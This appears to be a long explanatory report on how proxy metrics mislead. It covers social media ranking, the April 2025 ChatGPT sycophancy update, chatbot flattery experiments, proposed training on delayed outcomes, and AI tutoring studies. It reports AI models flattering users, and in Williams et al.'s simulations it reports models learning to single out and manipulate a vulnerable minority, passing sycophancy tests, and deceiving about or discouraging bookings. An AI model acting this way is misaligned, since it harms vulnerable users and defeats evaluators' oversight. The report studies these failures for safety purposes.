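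Even so, surveys can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms have found that predicted survey answers correlate with long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

There is much less evidence that any change in ranking makes people happier. Effects on general well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is not surprising, since leaving Facebook altogether changed well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. Companies have had more success with narrower problems, such as strangers sending unwanted messages to teenagers.

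On most platforms, only a few percent of people change the settings that give them more control, so the default matters far more than whether a setting exists. A lawsuit by Massachusetts against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made public internal figures on a feature that hides the number of likes. Only 0.72% of users turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default.

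Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exclude a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and allow independent audits. Facebook's own tests support waiting that long, since results published after one month would have made clickbait look beneficial. Publication would also mean outsiders didn't have to rely on leaks and business books. But if platforms published only time spent and retention, the results would not measure harm to people who keep coming back. Excluding individual users from changes also wouldn't reveal whether people are trapped by what everyone else is doing. Comparing whole towns or universities would be better at detecting this.

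*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) discusses remedies aimed at the trap itself, including taxes, limits on children's use and ways for groups to leave together. The researchers think their findings most strongly support regulating design features that penalize people for not having an account. Their experiments measured what students would pay for a shared break, but did not test any of these policies. A ban on one app might achieve less than the students' answers suggest. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people value other social apps much more when everyone loses TikTok than when they give it up alone, so many users would probably move to other apps together.

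The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, undergo independent audits and offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed is a simple way to meet the last requirement, but in the 2020 experiment, the roughly chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This was probably because the normal feeds used quality scores to rank such posts lower.

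## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: user approval as a training signal

A chatbot company can use people's reactions to change what its chatbot writes, whereas social media companies use them to choose among other people's posts. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over an update to ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good reason.

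### How approval entered the training

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained OpenAI's training in more detail. Engineers first train a model on examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers to prompts, software scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The total score combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

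OpenAI's account gives no weights, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the training combines just two scores, each between 0 and 1:

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and quality has the remaining 0.8, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Whenever approval has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more common.

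In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, two changes that each raise w by 0.2 would do damage only when combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

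*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that before this, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was popular with users, so engineers kept using the method, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

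### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure things like maths, coding and the quality of conversation. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The offline results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

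The A/B test favoured the update, known inside OpenAI as HH. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

Return visits were supposed to reveal bad changes at Bing, but at OpenAI they favoured one. Someone who gets useless search results notices within seconds. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant enjoys the conversation and may not learn that the plan is poor for a year. Users might have tired of the praise in a longer test, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to find out.

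The staff who talked to the model were less happy with it. OpenAI says that some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, managers had a warning from experienced people and chose to rely on the good numbers from users instead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It could also have measured sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

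The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But the March update had also improved its maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder kind.

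Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Such reports don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The HH version was in use for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of them.

### Experiments on flattery

Experiments give better evidence of what flattery does to people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery was. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models of the time sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

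The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI answer that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one of which was sycophantic, over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point further in the right than people who had talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

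Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also just as likely as the other group to call their chatbot objective or fair. Training a chatbot on these people's ratings would have made it more sycophantic.

However, the comparison model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between hearing that you were right and hearing that you were wrong, and we can't tell how much of that difference comes from flattery. The live experiment also concerned ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. It measured people's intentions just after the conversation and didn't check whether they later apologised.

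Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a fairer comparison, a neutral model that gave several points of view. They ran five studies with 3,075 American adults. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations in which they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The researchers chose these situations because careless agreement could do the most harm there.

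People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social contact than people who used the neutral one. Their average satisfaction was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised people's standards for their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points.

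The researchers did not find several of the effects they looked for. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. They were no less humble about their own opinions, and their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other chatbot groups. The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had classed that measure as exploratory in advance, so the result needs repeating before anyone puts much weight on it. Three weeks is too short to show whether the fall would grow or fade.

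In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, or worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral model did. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical model making people more willing to apologise, although the two teams asked different questions.

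Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants chose after a few minutes, and A/B tests collect this same kind of choice, which is weak evidence of what people would want if they knew how they would feel after three weeks.

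### Harm to a small minority

An average can also look fine when a chatbot behaves badly with only a few people. A year before these experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training on approval could produce this pattern. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

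In one simulation, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urge. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

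Little of this would appear in an average. In an invented example with 1,000 users, 980 are not susceptible, and 70% of them approve of the answers they get. Of the 20 susceptible users, 30% approve at first, which brings the total to 692 approvals. After training, the chatbot encourages the 20 to do what they want, and 90% of them approve. The total rises to 704, so the average improves slightly. Someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have more than a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

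The usual tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same after training as before. Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's test scores, which could make a developer overconfident. Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a simulated booking service, the chatbot stopped lying about whether it had booked a ticket and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

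The experiments used simulated users and fairly small models, and the researchers designed the ratings so that bad behaviour could earn high scores. The results do not show that OpenAI's training singled anyone out. But the corresponding minority of real users is about as hard to detect. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven of them.

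### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first.

The next major model, GPT-5, did much better on the new tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's results. On a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The reviewer welcomes this but worries that, in the long run, training against the flattery a test can detect will leave a subtler kind.

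OpenAI later extended the tests beyond flattery. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update and added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. By GPT-5.4, in 2026, OpenAI was also using samples of realistic conversations to estimate how often a new model would break its rules in actual use. It says the method has predicted very large increases in rule-breaking, but that the estimates are imperfect because people's use of ChatGPT keeps changing.

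Most of these tests look at what the model writes. It is less clear that OpenAI has changed how it defines success. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers had suggested such reminders months earlier, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Some of the researchers' colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The study also doesn't show whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappy people used ChatGPT more.

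OpenAI still counts whether people return each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Daily return was one of the measures on which the HH version had won. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

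### Ratings after simulated consequences

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

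Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. One chatbot falsely tells her that a certain model is 8K, and another admits that none of them are. If she rates the conversations immediately, she might give the false answer 5 out of 5 and the honest one 3. In the new method, a language model first simulates what happens next. The misled shopper buys the television, finds that it isn't 8K, and gives the conversation 1. The honest chatbot keeps its 3. Training on these later ratings instead of the immediate ones would reward the honest answer rather than the false one.

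A shopper's immediate rating depends on what she expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence her expectations. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation removes the incentive to mislead her, even if the simulation makes mistakes. A simulator might wrongly treat a television as 8K, but it would make the same mistake whatever the chatbot had said, so the chatbot would gain nothing by misleading her.

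They tested this by training small models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each task. They measured the benefit to a shopper whose purchase met her requirement as:

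benefit = lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price she paid

Someone who pays £1,000 when a suitable television costs £800 gets a benefit score of 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit score fell below zero. Both rose when training used simulated consequences.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained shopping chatbots. Participants rated the conversation twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

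| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that used only those ratings would have shown little difference between the chatbots. But people who used the one trained on immediate ratings ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

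Shopping suits this method unusually well because the shopper has one clear requirement, and a single fact shows whether it was met. If someone asks whether to leave his wife, the simulator would have to predict years of two people's lives, and nobody could check the prediction before using it for training. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. They found that models trained only on shopping became more truthful in other areas, but the improvement on a general test of sycophancy was slight. The models gave sycophantic answers in 66.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate ratings.

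### Training for longer horizons

Other researchers want companies to measure what happens to real users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. With their permission, the provider would ask them days or weeks later about things like regret and progress towards their goals.

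Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks of it the user may still be avoiding the truth. They describe three ways to include this in training, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- Score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
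- Train a second model to predict from the first part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward signal.
- Collect the eventual outcomes of whole conversations and train the chatbot to prefer the kind that end in less regret.

The predictions in the second proposal would work much like a surrogate index and could fail for the same reasons. If people who talk calmly to a chatbot usually feel better a month later, the prediction model will learn to give calm conversations high scores. A chatbot could then score well by soothing people who ought to be worried.

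Data on real outcomes are also scarce and slow to arrive. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual ways of following people over time, such as repeated diaries, are hard to scale, and that it is difficult to trace a change in someone's life to one chatbot feature when so much else affects it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the results of a six-month follow-up would often describe a version that no longer existed.

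This is a bigger obstacle to training than to testing. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between two versions takes about 6,400 people per group. If one user in twenty answers the survey, the company would have to ask 128,000 people in each group, which is easy with hundreds of millions of users. Training needs much more detailed data, because it depends on identifying which conversations, and which answers within them, made the difference.

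Follow-ups also raise a privacy problem. To learn whether its advice helped, a company would have to link what someone said about his marriage or his drinking to what happened to him afterwards. Anderson and colleagues reply that providers should ask permission and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement and other quick measures, and that this training can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. But people who agree to a follow-up may differ from those who decline, and someone in a crisis is probably less likely to answer.

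Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the mode, because many people will object to a company deciding what is good for them. The chatbot would give a short reason whenever it disagreed with users, and they could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that a company can still steer people by how it labels the options. Few people change their settings on social media, and most people who tried three styles of chatbot preferred the flattering one, so those who would benefit most from a more candid chatbot may never turn it on.

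Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, but that this could be about 100,000 people. Some protested that the newer model did not understand them in the same way, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Losing it made these people worse off if welfare means getting what one wants, but some of them may be better off without it if welfare depends on health or friendship. It is hard to see how OpenAI could know which ones.

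A score for well-being can also become a target. Denton and colleagues note that when recommendation systems moved from clicks to "long-term value", companies mostly made retention the new target. Well-being surveys would be closer to the real goal, but respondents would have spent weeks talking to the chatbot. The chatbot could raise the score by improving their lives or by persuading them that their lives had improved.

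Longer training horizons might make this worse by rewarding a chatbot for gradually changing how a person sees things. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but they attribute this to an unstable training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. A simulated outcome is safer in this respect because the chatbot can't influence the simulator. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups to evaluate models first, and training on them only once researchers have validated the follow-ups. A company could also keep some of its surveys out of training permanently. If scores then rose on the surveys used in training but stayed the same on the others, the company would have good reason to suspect that the chatbot had learned to improve the answers without helping the people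 who gave them.

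## Learning with AI help: assisted scores and unaided performance

It is much easier for a company to find out whether a chatbot taught someone algebra than whether its advice improved someone's marriage, because a teacher can take the chatbot away and set a test. The test measures unaided performance, which is what a person can do once the AI help is gone.

Schools and software companies mostly measure students' work while AI help is available. Suppose two students each hand in homework with 18 of 20 equations solved correctly. Anna solved them herself and asked a chatbot to check her work. Ben pasted the questions into the chatbot and copied the answers. On a test without AI, Anna gets 16 right and Ben gets 7. Their homework marks and completion rates were the same, and Ben may have been more satisfied with the chatbot because he finished in five minutes.

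Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines learning in a way that leaves the homework out altogether:

learning = unaided ability afterwards − unaided ability beforehand

Fan also cites psychologists' research on "desirable difficulties". People often remember more when practice feels hard, because they have to recall things, notice their own errors and correct them. If an AI tool does this work for them, that may both raise their practice scores and reduce how much they learn.

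Completion and satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in test scores. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that pushed students practising maths to get three answers right in a row. More students did so, but the rule did not by itself raise their scores on a later test. At the University of Massachusetts, one economics class was allowed to use AI and another, with the same lectures and exams, was not. The class with AI was more satisfied, but its test scores were no better, according to CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds*.

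### Two tutors built on GPT-4

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which had guardrails, and a control group without AI. The researchers then removed the AI tools and compared the groups' exam results.

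Both tutors used the same model. The guardrails were extra instructions for GPT Tutor, which was supposed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. If a student was stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, GPT Base could reply "x = 5", while GPT Tutor might reply "What can you subtract from both sides?"

In practice sessions, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group would have averaged 68 in practice and about 30 on the exam.

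The practice scores hid the harm from GPT Base, so a school that looked only at them would have concluded that both tutors worked. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so learned less. GPT Tutor's guardrails seem to have prevented most of this harm, though Fan cautions that failing to detect a loss does not prove there was none. The practice scores also greatly exaggerated the benefit of GPT Tutor, which more than doubled them but produced no clear gain in the exam.

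### Gains and losses in the 2026 trials

Most trials have been more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29.

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right and the AI group did 7.2 percentage points better. On a surprise second test a week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Students in the AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often,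 which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a fifth of the first gain.

The essays show how misleading assisted work can be. Students who had a chatbot do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, the same students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group. This group probably had only about seven students. Students who had instead mainly asked the chatbot to explain things kept most of their advantage on the tests.

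In a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University, students with early access to AI tools did better on homework but not on the exam that followed. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 75 students early access to a chatbot and a tool that commented on their draft proofs, while 78 students had to wait. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower after adjustment for earlier results. That difference could be chance, but the margin of error runs from −5.60 to +0.66, so any benefit to exam scores was probably small.

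By contrast, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found a sizeable gain in scores on supervised exams taken without AI. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, role-plays with simulated business contacts, and coaches that asked questions. Researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later. Compared with earlier years, exam scores improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the tools than in those without, or by 0.26 when each class counts equally.

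Satisfaction and engagement did not change significantly in that trial. A university that judged the tools by its course evaluations would have seen no benefit, so a poor proxy can hide gains as well as costs.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gain among 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Google trained the maths teachers and asked half of the classes to spend two periods a week with its Gemini chatbot for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which is important because Google was evaluating its own product. The classes asked to use Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

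### The fall in grades at Maryland

The worst result came from a University of Maryland study in October 2026, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors, and randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course pages. Where both groups taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Participation in online course activities was also lower, by 0.90 standard deviations. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the study, puts the fall in grades at 4.12 points out of 100 and says the share of assignments students handed in did not change significantly, so someone tracking only completion rates might have missed the problem.

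It is hard to see how the assistant could have caused the estimated fall of 2.88 points across all courses. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If only users were harmed, they would have had to lose about 20 points on average.

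The assistant may have affected people who never opened it, perhaps by making them feel freer to use other chatbots. The result could also be due to chance, because a few strict markers or weak classes could noticeably lower the average of a group of 15 instructors. The estimate across all courses was not significant at the usual 5% level. A final grade also reflects coursework and the instructor's marking, so it does not measure unaided performance alone. The trial is a good reason not to assume that offering an assistant helps, but it is weak evidence that using one lowers grades by this much.

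### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who mainly decided how students used AI | Outcome | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Students, in a supervised room | Test without AI a week later | +0.21 SD |
| Chen and colleagues | Students, doing homework | Next exam without AI | No significant change |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors | Supervised exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
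| Google | Teachers, in lessons | Independently run maths test | +0.26 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly students | Final grade in the same course | −0.37 SD |

(SD = standard deviations.)

The choice of test explains part of the variation in results. Homework and practice scores overstate how much AI helps students learn, because students can use it while they work. But results on exams taken without AI also range from a clear loss with GPT Base to a clear gain in the trial across 19 universities, so something else must matter too.

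The result also depends on what the control group does. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) found that an hour of AI tutoring raised scores on a test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, by about 6 percentage points, as much as an hour with an expert human tutor. However, the control group spent the hour watching unrelated videos, and everyone took the test soon afterwards. At Carnegie Mellon, the students without AI did the same homework as the others, which made it much harder to show a benefit from AI.

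The evidence on the design of the tool is better, because some experiments have randomly varied how people used the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these experiments. In four, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. But restrictions don't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), students who had to read on their own before they could use an AI tutor did 0.21 standard deviations worse than students with unrestricted access.

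Students can also get around guardrails. The chatbot at Carnegie Mellon had instructions to give hints and avoid complete proof steps. One student answered its questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and each time got more of the solution. Once everyone had access, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, after adjusting for earlier results and confidence. Struggling students may have asked for more help, so the messages did not necessarily cause the lower scores. Use of the feedback tool, which required students to submit an attempt first, showed no such pattern.

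Time may matter as much as design. At Middlebury, both groups spent about the same time studying, so the AI group could use any time it saved on writing to read more. At home, a student can stop early instead. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

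In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found signs of this on a much larger scale in ten years of records from the maths platform ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that have to be worked on screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, roughly a drop from 60% correct to 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds went up.

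Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and their estimate for the supervised tests is imprecise, with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. Still, a change in the curriculum or in the students would not easily explain why scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

Supervision probably helps by keeping students working on the problem. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers. In Maryland, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. These categories are too different for an exact comparison, and these trials did not compare the same tool with and without a teacher in charge. In the trial across 19 universities, some of the gain may have come from instructors thinking harder about their courses.

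Results also differ between students, so an average gain can leave weaker students with almost nothing. Google's figures imply that students one standard deviation above average in maths gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

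Most of these results fit the explanation that AI helps when learners still do most of the thinking. Hints, a teacher and a fixed study period all make learners more likely to do that thinking. Fan considers the explanation a strong candidate but not established, because experiments can randomly assign a tool but not how students think while using it.

### Skills at work

Adults also learn at work, where employers rarely set exams. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January by the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

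Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes, compared with about 25 for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they check what an AI has written. How AI affects programmers' output and the quality of their code is a separate question.

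As with the students, how the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use it, so those who scored higher may have been more curious to begin with. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so its scores can't be used to judge whether the gap would have closed after a few weeks of using Trio.

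Experienced people may lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

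A hospital that measured detection only while the software was running would not see this drop. But the study compares different patients in two periods, so detection could have fallen without any loss of skill if the later patients were healthier or the doctors were busier. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software. A stronger study would give the software to randomly chosen doctors and later test everyone without it, much as Google showed both groups of users the same ads after its experiments.

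Unaided skill may not matter much where the tool is always available and nearly always right. Few people mind being slow at long division, for example. It matters more for a doctor who may move to a hospital without the software, or a programmer who has to notice when an AI makes a mistake. Anyone who thinks knowledge is good for people in itself will see its loss as a harm even if the tool never fails.

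### Testing without the help

Tests without AI are the simplest remedy, and they are more informative after a delay. In one experiment that Fan describes, 120 students studied either with a chatbot or in the traditional way. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. A test on the same afternoon can't show what people will forget, and announcing a test in advance lets them revise for it.

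Testing people before they have access to AI is just as important. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles in which AI was available only in the second phase. In the last phase, people who had asked for AI help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Those who asked for help may have been weaker from the start, which can be checked only with results from the first phase.

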